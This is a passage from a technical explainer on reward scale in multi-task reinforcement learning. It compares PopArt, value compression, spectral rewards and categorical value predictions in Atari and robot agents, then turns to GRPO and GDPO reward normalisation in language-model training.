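PopArt's separate value outputs add weights to the network. To check whether these weights explained the gain, Hessel and colleagues trained an agent with separate outputs but no normalisation. It did slightly worse than plain IMPALA with both clipped and true rewards, so the gain came from the normalisation.

The loss fits the earlier point that updates to the shared layers grow faster with returns when each task has its own output weights, but it was small and could be due to chance.

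This control doesn't separate the effects of PopArt's parts. The method rescales the critic's and the policy's updates together, and Hessel and colleagues didn't test either change alone.

PopArt's running means rose and fell with the agent's scores during training. With true rewards, the mean for Crazy Climber became more than 160 times as large as the mean for Bowling. In Q\*bert, the mean also followed temporary collapses in the agent's play, which a scale fixed in advance could not have done.

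### Thirty levels in DeepMind Lab

Hessel and colleagues repeated the comparison on 30 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments that the agent sees through a first-person camera. The levels test skills such as navigation, memory and laser tag. All agents learned from rewards that a different rule had already squashed. The rule takes the hyperbolic tangent of each reward, which lies between -1 and 1, and multiplies it by 5 if it is positive and by 0.3 if it is negative. (The paper prints a minus sign before the 0.3, which would turn penalties into gains and is presumably a misprint.)

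Under this rule, a reward of 1 becomes 3.8, a reward of 10 becomes 5, and a penalty of -1 becomes about -0.23. The rule is meant to encourage exploration, but it changes the goal, as clipping does. A gamble that wins 1 point with probability 0.1 and loses 1 point with probability 0.9 loses 0.8 points on average. After squashing, its average is about +0.18, so maximising the squashed reward would favour accepting it.

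PopArt raised the mean score on the training levels from 60.6% to 73.5%, with each level's score capped at 100%. On the test set, which replaces two of the levels with versions the agent hasn't seen, the mean rose from 58.4% to 72.8%. Hessel and colleagues ran the whole tuning procedure three times for each agent, and every PopArt run beat every run without it. When they added an auxiliary task that helps the network learn useful image features, PopArt's advantage was still about 10 points. These results make it less likely that the Atari gain was specific to one benchmark or due to a lucky run.

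### What the medians hide

The median over 57 games is the score in the game ranked 29th. A median above 100% means that the agent beat the human tester in at least 29 games, but it could have failed completely in the other 28.

The median of 0.3% shows that the agent with true rewards and no PopArt learned next to nothing in more than half the games, but the agent may have played some of the others well. The learning rules should produce rapid progress in the games with the largest returns. Hessel and colleagues report per-game scores for both PopArt agents but only one plain IMPALA agent, apparently the clipped one, so their results don't show whether this happened.

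A few high-scoring games may have crowded out the rest, or large errors may have disrupted learning in every game. The second explanation is somewhat less likely because the limit on gradient length shrinks the largest steps without changing each game's share of them.

Hessel and colleagues don't mention repeated Atari runs, so the gap between PopArt's 107.0% with true rewards and 110.7% with clipped rewards is too small to show that clipping is better. Their text also gives the first figure as 101%. The gains of 51 and 107 points from PopArt are much harder to attribute to chance.

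PopArt also doesn't guarantee similar learning across games, because it divides by the spread of a game's *returns*, while the policy learns from advantages, the errors that remain after the critic's prediction. Suppose two games both have a spread of 10. In one, returns vary mainly because some levels offer more reward than others, and the critic predicts them to within about 1 point. In the other, they vary by chance, and the typical error is 10. After normalisation, the typical advantages are 0.1 and 1, so the noisier game changes the policy ten times as much per step, though many of those changes cancel out.

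### Should every task have equal weight?

Van Hasselt and Hessel write that PopArt lets an agent treat games as having "equal learning value". That is a reasonable aim for a benchmark, where Pong matters no more than Boxing. They also suggest that automatic normalisation could help agents trade off several objectives without manual scaling, but equal weight would be the wrong choice when some objectives matter more than others.

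PopArt can even erase priorities that a designer set on purpose. Suppose a warehouse robot learns to sort parcels and to stop in emergencies, and its designer multiplies all the rewards for emergency stops by 10 because they matter more. PopArt cancels that factor, because σ for the task also grows tenfold. To keep the priority, the designer has to apply a weight *after* normalisation:

change in the policy weights ∝ wᵢ · (G − vᵢ(s))/σᵢ · ∇ log π(a | s)

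If wᵢ is 10 for emergency stops and 1 for sorting, an improvement of one standard deviation on emergency stops counts ten times as much as the same improvement on sorting. Normalisation makes the weights easier to interpret, because they no longer depend on the units of the rewards, but the designer still has to choose them.

Equal weight may also be wrong when tasks differ in difficulty. An agent gains little from more training on a game it has mastered, while a hard game may need more than an equal share of practice. Hessel and colleagues suggest combining PopArt with active sampling, which trains the agent more on the tasks where it can learn most.

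In *One Model for All Tasks*, Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) found that a shared agent can fail on hard games even when reward size doesn't directly multiply its updates. They trained UniZero, an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment, on eight Atari games. UniZero predicts rewards and values as categories, and its policy learns to imitate the results of its own search. It learned Pong steadily, but its scores in Seaquest and Chopper Command rose and then collapsed.

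Pu and colleagues blame the collapse on interference within the shared network and on gradients from the easier games, which they say overwhelmed those from the harder ones. Many of the network's units stopped responding to inputs around the time of the collapse. That timing fits their account but doesn't show which change caused the other.

Pu and colleagues tried balancing the gradients directly, using a method that first rescales each game's gradient to match the size of its loss, then adjusts how much each game counts to reduce conflict. It helped in some games but not consistently, and made each training step about 40% slower. They had more success with a mixture of experts, in which the network sends different inputs through different groups of weights, and they used this design in their improved agent, ScaleZero.

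A variant of ScaleZero tested on 18 control tasks weighted the tasks unequally. Once the agent's score on a task passed a set threshold, it stopped collecting experience from that task and training on it. The variant also froze the network weights learned so far, which protected the solved tasks, and added small sets of new weights for the others. It matched the performance of separate agents with 71.5% of the interactions that ordinary ScaleZero needed. The saving can't be credited to the unequal weighting alone, because the network also gained new weights during training.

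### Later agents for many games

A year after the PopArt experiment, Song, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) trained 24 agents in *V-MPO*, each on all 57 games. They used PopArt with a separate value output for each game and also capped rewards at 1. Each agent had different settings, which stayed fixed during training, and all 24 reached a higher median than the best PopArt-IMPALA run. Some passed the human median after about 4 billion frames, or 70 million per game.

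The cap may have mattered more for V-MPO than for IMPALA. V-MPO keeps the half of each batch with the highest advantages and weights each remaining action in proportion to exp(A/η), where A is the advantage and η is a learned temperature. If η is 1, an advantage of 2 gives a weight of about 7, and an advantage of 20 gives a weight of about 485 million. The V-MPO paper describes PopArt as part of the value function and doesn't specify whether PopArt also rescales the advantages in this formula. If PopArt doesn't rescale them, a game with large true rewards could receive nearly all the weight in a mixed batch.

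Song and colleagues removed the cap on rewards when they trained agents on single games. In Ms. Pac-Man, such an agent approached 300,000 points in 30 minutes of play, about 60 times the 4,964 points of the 2016 PopArt agent. The newer agent also had a different learning rule and a much more powerful network, so removing the cap can't explain the whole difference. Still, the result shows that an agent can learn very strong play from unclipped rewards.

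*ARROW* (2026), a study of agents that learn tasks one after another, balances its Atari games by multiplying each game's rewards by a fixed number, from 0.001 in Crazy Climber to 1 in Boxing, instead of using PopArt or clipping. Without this scaling, agents learned the games with smaller rewards less well. A constant multiplier leaves each game's best policy unchanged, and the agent doesn't need to know which game it is playing. But the researchers had to train a separate agent on each game first to find suitable numbers. They also tried rescaling advantages with an automatic, non-linear method, but rejected it because it hurt performance on single games.

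Robotics researchers often write the rewards themselves and can adjust their sizes by hand. Narendra, Maribjonov and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, train one policy on several tasks for a robot arm. Their reward formula has adjustable weights for success and progress in each task and for penalties for events such as collisions. These weights let them balance the tasks directly, but each new task adds more weights to tune.

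Imitation largely avoids the problem. An agent that learns to copy an expert's actions typically minimises −log π(a | s), where a is the expert's action. If the policy gives that action a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69, whether the action earned 1 point or 1,000. Some imitation methods, such as decision transformers, also give the network a desired return, so reward scale can still affect its inputs, but it doesn't multiply the loss. But someone has to supply good examples, and an agent trained only on a fixed set of them can't improve through its own play.

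More recent agents that learn many games from their own play usually train on far less data. Pu and colleagues estimate that ScaleZero learned 26 Atari games with about 0.2% of the data that PopArt-IMPALA used. Its mean human-normalised score was 39% and its median was 16%. Twenty-six separate UniZero agents, one per game, reached a mean of 38% and a median of 21%. A single UniZero agent trained on all the games reached 31% and 16%, so ScaleZero's design raised the shared agent's mean but not its median.

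*Mixture-of-World Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean of 110.4% for a single agent trained on the same 26 games. Twenty-six separate agents of an earlier type, STORM, averaged 114.2% and took up twice as much storage. A few games with very high percentages can dominate these means. The separate STORM agents also scored far higher than the separate UniZero agents, so the gap between the two shared agents doesn't show which handles reward scale better.

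Zhang and colleagues state their goal as maximising the sum of the returns from all tasks, which would give high-scoring games more weight, but several parts of their training reduce that weight. The agent learns compressed values, and games with similar gradients share a critic. The program also gives the loss Lₖ of each game's world model, the part of the network that predicts what will happen next, a learned scale σₖ and minimises

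Lₖ/σₖ + ln(1 + σₖ)

The logarithm stops the program from making σₖ arbitrarily large. At the best σₖ, the weighted loss is

Lₖ/σₖ = 2 / (1 + √(1 + 4/Lₖ))

A loss of 100 becomes about 0.99 and a loss of 0.01 becomes about 0.095, so the ratio between them shrinks from 10,000 to about 10. The games' losses are then much closer, but still not equal.

When training the policy, the program divides advantages by the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns in a batch, or by 1 if that range is less than 1. Dividing several games' advantages by the same range leaves the imbalance between the games unchanged.

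A simpler shared agent, made by adding task labels to STORM, failed to learn effectively, even when Zhang and colleagues gave it several image encoders. They trace the failure to its world model, which made much larger errors in predicting how the games would unfold.

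## Can large values be compressed without losing the difference between rewards?

An agent can learn from the true rewards while working with smaller numbers if its network predicts a compressed version of each value. This method, called value compression, preserves the best policy when the outcome of every action is certain. When outcomes depend on chance, it can make the agent prefer the worse option. Methods that predict values as categories can avoid this error, but only if they undo any compression before averaging.

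### Squashing the value instead of the reward

Pohlen and colleagues train the network to predict h(z) in place of a value z, where

h(z) = sign(z)·(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + ε·z

and ε is 0.01. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points, the first ghost 200 and the fourth 1,600. As values, these become 2.42, 15.18 and 55.01. They stay in the same order because h always rises, but the largest is now 23 times the smallest instead of 160 times.

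The agent can't simply add a reward to a compressed value, because the two are in different units. To build a target, it first converts its estimate for the next state back into points, then adds the reward and compresses the result:

target = h(r + γ · max h⁻¹(Q(s′, a′)))

Suppose the agent eats a pellet worth 10 points and its best estimate for the next state is 15.18, which stands for 200 points. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target is h(10 + 0.99 × 200) = h(208), or 15.54. Adding 10 to 0.99 × 15.18 would have given 25.0, which stands for about 460 points. Pohlen and colleagues call their update the transformed Bellman operator, which is the ordinary Bellman operator with h and its inverse added.

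The small term ε·z limits how much errors grow when the agent converts a compressed value back into points. An error of 1 in the compressed value becomes an error of at most 1/ε, or 100 points, whereas without the term it could grow without limit as values get larger. The term also weakens compression at the top of the range. Above about 10,000 points, ε·z is larger than the square root, and a value of a million shrinks only to about 11,000.

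Compression applies the same function h to every task, so it needs no running statistics or task labels. It narrows the gap between tasks but doesn't close it. The table uses tasks A and B again, with returns of 1 and 100, separate output weights and estimates that are 10% too low. It also includes a logarithmic function, sign(z)·ln(|z| + 1), which a later agent used.

| What the network predicts | Shared-layer update, task A | Shared-layer update, task B | B relative to A |
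|---|---|---|---|
| The value itself | 0.09 | 900 | 10,000 times |
| h(value) | 0.014 | 5.8 | 400 times |
| Logarithm | 0.033 | 0.47 | 14 times |

These figures apply only to the value network. In an actor-critic agent, the policy learns from advantages measured in points, so compressing the critic's predictions does not fix the imbalance between the tasks' policy updates.

### How chance can reverse a choice

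In a task without chance, the true value of an action satisfies Q*(s, a) = r + γ · max Q*(s′, a′). Applying h to both sides gives

h(Q*(s, a)) = h(r + γ · max h⁻¹(h(Q*(s′, a′))))

The right-hand side is the compressed target computed from h(Q*). Learning therefore settles at the compressed true values, and the action with the highest compressed value is also the best action.

This argument fails when outcomes are random, because the agent then averages compressed outcomes. The average of square roots is lower than the square root of the average, unless all the outcomes are equal. Suppose an agent can take 20 points for certain or a 10% chance of 399 points. The gamble is worth 39.9 points on average, nearly twice as much. With ε set to 0 for simplicity, the certain reward becomes √21 − 1 = 3.58. The gamble becomes 0.1 × (√400 − 1) = 1.9, which converts back to 7.4 points, so the agent takes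 the certain 20. Setting ε to 0.01 raises the compressed values to 3.78 and 2.30, and the agent makes the same choice.

The next table compares clipping and compression, again with ε at 0.

| Option | Average true reward | Average clipped reward | Average compressed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points for certain | 20 | 1 | 3.58 |
| 399 points with probability 0.1 | 39.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| +1 with probability 0.9, -100 with probability 0.1 | -9.1 | +0.8 | -0.53 |
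| +1 with probability 0.9, -15 with probability 0.1 | -0.6 | +0.8 | +0.07 |
| No gamble | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent trained on compressed rewards avoids the clipped agent's worst mistake, which is accepting the gamble that can lose 100 points, but it still accepts the one that can lose 15. Compression shrinks large gains and large losses alike, so the agent is too cautious about pursuing rare large gains and too willing to risk rare large losses.

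Pohlen and colleagues acknowledge that when outcomes are random, learning may converge to values other than the compressed true values. Their proof that it converges at all requires a discount factor below 1/(0.51 × 100), or about 0.02, but they used 0.999. The Atari emulator is deterministic, which limits this problem in these games, although outcomes can still be unpredictable from the last few frames, which are the network's only input.

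Compression is more likely to make value estimates too low in actor-critic agents, because the critic estimates the average return under a policy that samples its actions, so returns vary even in a deterministic game. A low estimate does little harm as a baseline, since it shifts the advantages of all actions in that state equally. It does more harm when the agent uses it in place of the rest of the return, because the agent then undervalues actions that lead to states with variable outcomes.

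### Compression in Atari agents

Pohlen and colleagues tested compression in an agent that also learned from an expert player's recorded games. They also added a temporal consistency loss, which discouraged each update from changing the estimate for the next state. This allowed them to raise the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999, so the agent looked about ten times as far ahead. They trained the agent separately on 42 Atari games, using the true rewards and the same settings for every game.

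The version with the larger network beat the average human in 40 of the 42 games and reached a median human-normalised score of 702%. Ape-X DQN, the agent it was based on, had a median of 421% on the same games. In Bowling, where clipping gives the same reward for knocking down one pin or ten, the new agent scored 211 points and Ape-X DQN scored 18. In Ms. Pac-Man, the new agent scored 20,873 points, three times the average human's score but well below the expert's best game of 55,021.

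The demonstrations and the longer horizon could account for much of this. To isolate the effect of compression, the researchers removed only compression from the agent in six games. The agent still learned stably, but its scores were significantly worse. The Huber loss probably contributed to the stability by limiting the influence of large errors.

Pohlen and colleagues also tried PopArt in place of compression. It learned some of the games but did significantly worse overall. They suspect that the expert demonstrations caused this by putting highly rewarding states into the training batches before PopArt's statistics had adjusted. Starting PopArt with a very large spread, as van Hasselt and colleagues had suggested, might have prevented this.

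Compression soon spread to other agents, including R2D2 (2019), a distributed Q-learning agent with a memory, and Agent57 (2020), then the strongest Atari agent. Dann and Thangarajah (2021), in *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as the dominant way to learn from unclipped Atari rewards at the time. R2D2 and Agent57 trained a new network for each game, so their scores don't show how well compression balances games that share a network.

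### Rewards that grow during an episode

Dann and Thangarajah studied reward imbalance within a single task. In Video Pinball, a bonus multiplier rises until the player loses the ball, so later rewards tend to be larger. They suspected that these rewards would dominate the updates and make the agent worse at the early part of the game, which it has to play well to reach the later part.

Two games were built to test this. Ponglantis begins as Pong and switches to Atlantis once the player has scored 10 points. Rewards in Atlantis are about 1,000 times as large, and the game ends when the player loses a life there. Exponential Pong is ordinary Pong with each reward multiplied by 2ⁿ, where n is the player's score so far, so the last point can be worth about a million.

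Over five runs, a DQN with compression and an agent with PopArt both essentially failed at Exponential Pong. In Ponglantis, PopArt hardly got beyond the Pong phase, while compression made some progress. With ε at 0.01, compression maps values of 1 and 1,000 to 0.42 and 40.6, so the larger is still 96 times the smaller. PopArt divides all targets by the same spread, so Pong's rewards shrink to almost zero once the agent has seen Atlantis.

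The researchers then reduced the Atlantis rewards. Compression did much better when the rewards were divided by 10, but PopArt learned reliably only when they were divided by 100. Compression could therefore cope with a jump of about 100 times, and PopArt with a jump of about 10 times.

When Atlantis came first, all the agents improved steadily, which suggests that the order of the rewards matters as well as their range. But nearly all the points in that version come from Atlantis, so the total scores can't show how well the agents later played Pong.

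Dann and Thangarajah's method, Spectral DQN, splits each reward into components. The first component covers the first point of reward, the second covers the next 2 points, the third covers the next 4, and so on. Each component's value is the fraction of its range that the reward fills. A reward of 6.5 becomes 1, 1 and 0.875, because 1 + 2 + 0.875 × 4 = 6.5. The 21 components they used can represent rewards of up to about two million.

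The network learns a separate value for each component. Each component's reward is at most 1, so its return is at most 100 at a discount factor of 0.99. To choose an action, the agent multiplies the component values by 1, 2, 4 and so on, and adds them up. The average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages, so randomness in the rewards doesn't bias the total, and the 10% chance of 399 points gets its correct value of 39.9.

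Using the same weights in the *loss* would let the largest rewards dominate again. Spectral DQN instead divides each component's updates to the hidden layers by the variance of its targets, as PopArt does for each task. Without this correction, performance collapsed in four of six ordinary Atari games.

Spectral DQN learned to beat the computer player comfortably in Exponential Pong and scored far more than the other agents in Ponglantis. In the six ordinary games, it outscored both other agents in Bowling, Chopper Command and Video Pinball, scored less than the compression agent in Centipede, and roughly matched or outscored both in the other two. None of these six games has jumps in reward as large as those in Ponglantis, so Dann and Thangarajah think smaller targets and richer learned features explain part of the gain.

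A logarithm would compress large values more strongly, but Dann and Thangarajah explain that Pohlen and colleagues avoided it because its inverse, the exponential, grows ever steeper and can magnify errors without limit. They also cite a 2019 agent by van Seijen and colleagues that used a logarithm and performed about as well as DQN, but only with clipped rewards and a discount factor of 0.96. At 0.99 it did much worse. A factor of 0.96 discounts later rewards too heavily for Bowling, where the reward for a spare arrives about 100 frames later than the reward for an ordinary throw. With that factor, an agent would get a higher discounted return by knocking down nine pins every time.

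### Predicting a value as probabilities

Categorical value learning changes the loss as well as the prediction. The researcher chooses a fixed set of possible values, called bins, and the network gives each one a probability. If bin i stands for the value bᵢ and has probability pᵢ, the value estimate is

v = p₁·b₁ + p₂·b₂ + p₃·b₃ + ...

A common way to train such a network is with *two-hot* targets, which divide the probability between the two nearest bins. With a bin at every tenth point, a target of 37 puts 0.3 on the bin at 30 and 0.7 on the bin at 40, for an average of 37. If y₁, y₂ and so on are the target's probabilities, the network minimises the cross-entropy, a standard classification loss:

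loss = −(y₁·ln p₁ + y₂·ln p₂ + y₃·ln p₃ + ...)

The network applies the softmax function to one raw output per bin to get its probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to raw output i is pᵢ − yᵢ, the predicted probability of bin i minus its target probability. Both lie between 0 and 1, so the gradient can't exceed 1 in size, even if the bins stand for millions of points. With a squared error, the corresponding gradient is the error itself. The output weights don't have to grow with the returns either, because they produce probabilities. This removes both causes of the quadratic growth in the lower layers.

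Even when gradients are limited, one task's can be much larger than another's. Suppose tasks A and B share just two bins, at 0 and 100, and both estimates are again 10% too low. Task A's target puts a probability of 0.01 on the upper bin and its estimate puts 0.009 there, so the gradient is 0.001. Task B's target puts 1 on the upper bin and its estimate puts 0.9 there, so the gradient is 0.1. Task B's gradient is 100 times as large because task A's whole range covers only a small part of the gap between the bins.

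Evenly spaced bins work poorly when returns differ widely. C51, a categorical agent from 2017, covered returns from -10 to 10. Dann and Thangarajah doubted that it could handle unclipped rewards without an impractical number of bins or a great loss of precision. Later agents have either spaced the bins unevenly or normalised each task's rewards first.

### Where DreamerV3 takes the average

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) used unevenly spaced bins in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. Their agent, DreamerV3, learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on sequences of events that the model predicts. They trained a separate agent for each of more than 150 tasks, all with the same settings, and report that DreamerV3 was the first to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data or a training curriculum.

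DreamerV3 uses the logarithmic function from the table above, which Hafner and colleagues call *symlog*:

symlog(z) = sign(z)·ln(|z| + 1)

Its 255 bins are evenly spaced from -20 to 20 on this scale, so they reach values of about 485 million. Neighbouring bins at the upper end differ by about 17%. If tasks A and B used these bins, correcting a 10% error would move about a third of the probability from one bin to the next for task A, and about two thirds for task B. Their gradients would differ by a factor of about 2 instead of 100.

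A value estimate requires two further steps: averaging over the bins and undoing the logarithm. The first version of the paper, from January 2023, averages first. With symexp as the inverse of symlog, its estimate is

v = symexp(p₁·b₁ + p₂·b₂ + ...)

Logarithmic compression underestimates uncertain rewards even more than square-root compression does. A 10% chance of 399 points is worth 39.9 points on average. The average of ln(1 + reward) is 0.1 × ln 400, or 0.60, which converts back to only 0.8 points, compared with 7.4 for square-root compression.

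The revised version of April 2024 undoes the logarithm first and then averages:

v = p₁·symexp(b₁) + p₂·symexp(b₂) + ...

It also divides each two-hot target between neighbouring bins according to their distances in points. If the network learns the right probabilities, the gamble's estimated value is then 39.9, so the revised agent can use logarithmic bins without the bias. However, small errors in the probabilities can change the estimate a lot. A mistaken probability of 0.001 on a bin at 100,000 adds 100 points. In the earlier version, the same mistake would add about 1% to an estimate of several hundred.

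Hafner and colleagues found that predicting categories sped up learning, especially with sparse rewards. They think this is because returns in such tasks tend to be either near zero or well above it, and a single number can't represent both groups the way a set of probabilities can. DreamerV3 still scales the returns it uses to train its policy, because the categorical loss corrects for scale only in the critic. It divides them by the same kind of percentile range that Zhang and colleagues' shared agent uses.

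### DreamerV3's methods in another agent

*Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* tests whether DreamerV3's methods help PPO, which learns without a model of its environment. The researchers trained a separate agent on each of 57 Atari games, with and without reward clipping, and on each of 35 simulated control tasks whose returns always lie between 0 and 1,000. They added the methods to PPO one at a time, then removed them one at a time from the full set. They ran each Atari experiment three times and each control experiment five times.

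With clipped rewards, PPO did about equally well with and without the full set. With unclipped rewards, the full set recovered most of the performance that ordinary PPO achieved with clipping, though it stayed slightly behind. Most of this recovery came from symlog, which greatly improved PPO on unclipped Atari rewards when added alone and was the only method whose removal from the full set hurt performance there.

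Part of symlog's benefit may come from PPO's limit on changes to the value estimate, which the experiments left on at 0.1. In a game with returns in the thousands, 0.1 points is a tiny step, so ordinary PPO may have had too little time to learn the values. On symlog's logarithmic scale, the same step changes a large value by about 10%.

Two-hot predictions did not help PPO. Without symlog, the researchers spread 255 bins evenly from -15,000 to 15,000 for unclipped Atari games. Neighbouring bins were therefore 118 points apart, and a return of 1 instead of 0 changed the target's weights by less than one percentage point. But even with symlog, two-hot predictions did worse than ordinary PPO across the 57 games, so poor spacing can't be the whole explanation. These experiments used the January 2023 calculation, which is biased when outcomes depend on chance, and the researchers caution that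 their results may not apply to DreamerV3.

### Categorical values in shared agents

Nauman and colleagues give the most direct evidence about agents that share a network. Their method combines a large value network, learned task labels and a categorical loss. Like C51, it predicts the distribution of returns instead of a single number. They tested it on 283 tasks from five sets of environments, including robot control and Atari, using the same settings for every task.

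In their comparison of gradients on nine humanoid tasks, described earlier, the version with the categorical loss had the most even gradients and benefited most from learning the tasks together. One of the squared-error versions used the same reward normalisation, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the loss, at least for these tasks.

The researchers also tested every combination of the method's three parts on the same tasks, and removing any part lowered performance. They then averaged each part's contribution over every order of adding the parts. By this measure, the larger network accounts for 62% of the improvement, and the categorical loss and task labels together account for the other 38%.

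These results show that categories can improve on normalisation, but not that they can replace it. The agent's bins cover a fixed range, so the agent still needs normalised rewards to keep its values within that range. The categorical loss also improved agents trained on a single task, so some of its benefit does not come from balancing tasks.

The reported gains are larger for the full method. On 20 harder humanoid tasks, the shared agent needed about half as much experience as the best separate agents and a fortieth of the gradient updates. This comparison tests all three parts of the method at once, so it does not isolate the effect of any one part.

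In *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples*, Liu and colleagues use categorical predictions without reward normalisation. They trained their agent, EZ-M, which plans with a learned model, on nine humanoid tasks and separately on 14 that included controlling the robot's hands. They repeated each run three times, with a budget of a million steps per run. EZ-M solved the task or achieved the best published result in seven of the nine tasks and 10 of the 14. It had 16 million weights, compared with a billion in the version of Nauman and colleagues' agent that Liu and colleagues describe.

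EZ-M shows that a shared agent can learn these tasks without normalised rewards, but the study doesn't show how much the categorical loss contributes. Liu and colleagues didn't replace it with a squared error or test whether adding reward normalisation would help. Their tests instead removed the separate store of experience for each task, the task labels, or an extra loss that keeps predicted rewards and values consistent. Removing the separate stores reduced performance most.

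Other parts of EZ-M also reduce its sensitivity to reward scale. Its planner rescales values to between 0 and 1 before comparing them, and the policy learns to imitate the planner's chosen action. The size of the policy's updates therefore doesn't depend directly on the rewards, unlike in an ordinary actor-critic agent. The nine humanoid tasks also have similar success scores, which makes them a milder test than Atari. In Atari, categorical predictions didn't prevent the shared agent UniZero from collapsing in two games.

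## Does the same imbalance arise when language models are trained on several tasks or rewards?

A language model trained on several tasks or rewards can also favour one over another, but often for different reasons than an Atari agent. The usual training method cancels out the scale of the rewards for each prompt, so a task scored out of 100 gets no larger updates than a task scored out of 1. Scale still matters when a researcher adds several rewards together. Even tasks with identical scoring rules can produce gradients of very different sizes.

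### How group-relative training works

Here the language model is the policy. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. In many current systems, a program checks the finished answer, for example against a known solution, and gives one reward for the whole answer.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used way to learn from such rewards. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, often between 4 and 16, and the program scores them all. Each answer's advantage is

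A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Every token in the answer gets this advantage. The update makes tokens in above-average answers more likely and tokens in below-average answers less likely, and it limits probability changes the same way PPO does.

Suppose four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantage is 1.73 for the correct answer and -0.58 for each wrong one. If the correct answer earned 100 instead, the mean and standard deviation would both be 100 times as large, and the advantages would stay the same. Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the advantages unchanged.

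GRPO also uses the group's mean reward as its baseline instead of a critic, so the quadratic growth of updates in a value network's lower layers can't occur.

### What the division leaves uneven

PopArt uses one standard deviation for each task, whereas GRPO uses one for each prompt. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. As McKenzie, Hansen and Wang (2026) point out in *Manifold Bandits*, this happens with prompts the model always solves and prompts it always fails.

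The share of groups with identical rewards differs between tasks. With eight answers per prompt, a model that solves each problem half the time gets identical rewards in fewer than 1% of groups. At a success rate of 95%, the share is 66%, so the easier task contributes about a third as many useful prompts. With rewards of 0 and 1, reward variance peaks at a success rate of 50%, and a task's influence fades as the model masters it. This partly reverses the feedback loop in Atari, where returns and updates grow as the agent improves.

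Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to rare outcomes, as the following table shows for groups of eight.

| Correct answers | Correct answer minus mean | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 2.65 | -0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 | -1 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.38 | -2.65 |

Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *GoLongRL*, object that this division favours very easy and very hard prompts over those of medium difficulty, from which the model often learns most. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, but tasks whose rewards vary more then get larger updates, which brings back the imbalance between tasks.

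The division can also magnify trivial differences. Suppose a program scores four summaries by their overlap with a reference text, and the scores are 0.50, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.51. The advantages are -1, 1, -1 and 1, the same as if the scores had been 0, 1, 0 and 1.

Answer length can also create an imbalance between tasks. The original GRPO formula averages over the tokens of each answer, so a long answer counts as much as a short one. Dr. GRPO instead divides by a fixed number of tokens, so a 4,000-token answer has ten times the total weight of a 400-token answer with the same advantage. This favours tasks that need long answers.

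### Adding rewards before normalising

Researchers often reward an answer for several qualities, add the rewards together, and apply GRPO to the sum. Suppose one reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and another scores style from 0 to 100. The next table compares normalising the sum with normalising each reward before adding them.

| Answer | Correctness | Style | Sum | Advantage from the sum | Advantage from separate normalisation |
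|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 40 | 41 | -1.27 | -0.26 |
| B | 1 | 50 | 51 | -0.62 | +0.37 |
| C | 0 | 80 | 80 | +1.27 | +0.26 |
| D | 0 | 70 | 70 | +0.62 | -0.37 |

When the program normalises the sum, the style reward determines the ranking, and training makes both wrong answers more likely. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can't fix this, because it scales both rewards by the same factor. Adam's rescaling of a shared gradient has the same limitation.

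When the rewards are normalised separately, correctness contributes 1 or -1 and style contributes between -1.26 and 1.26. Answer B, the better written of the two correct answers, now ranks first. Answer C is wrong but still has a positive advantage, because the two rewards have equal weight. If the researcher doubles the weight of correctness after normalising, both correct answers get positive advantages and both wrong ones get negative ones.

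*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that normalises each reward within the group, adds the results and then normalises the sum over the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't enlarge the updates.

Their main argument is that GRPO can lose information even when all rewards have the same scale. Suppose two answers to a prompt are each scored on two rewards of 0 or 1, and the first answer earns neither. GRPO gives the second answer the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO gives it twice the advantage for earning both as for earning one.

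### Does separate normalisation help?

Liu and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools. A correctness reward ranged from -3 to 3, and a format reward was 0 or 1. The table gives averages over five runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
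| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

GRPO and the version without the division used the same summed rewards, so the wider range of the correctness reward can't by itself explain the score of 0%. The cause may be groups where all the answers are equally correct and differ only in format. Ordinary GRPO scales these small differences up to match those in other groups. Without the division, they stay small, and groups that differ in correctness can outweigh them.

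Equal reward ranges don't guarantee balance either. In a mathematics experiment, Liu and colleagues gave one reward of 1 for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Under both GRPO and GDPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to keep its answers short within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. The model improved on length first because shortening an answer is much easier than solving a hard problem.

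Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often a larger model exceeded the limit. GRPO's formula suggests that this may be partly because the weight cancels when all the answers in a group are wrong, since only the length reward then varies and GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. GDPO applies weights after normalising each reward, so they don't cancel, but lowering the weight had little effect there either. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in difficulty.

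Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, this raised the larger model's accuracy under GDPO from 53.1% to 57.7%. The share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the 85.6% before training.

GDPO's advantage over GRPO was less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. GDPO scored higher on AIME with all three models tested, but GRPO was slightly more accurate on several other mathematics tests with the two larger models. With three rewards for programming, the two methods passed similar shares of tests, while GDPO produced fewer bugs and overlong answers.

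### When one signal takes over

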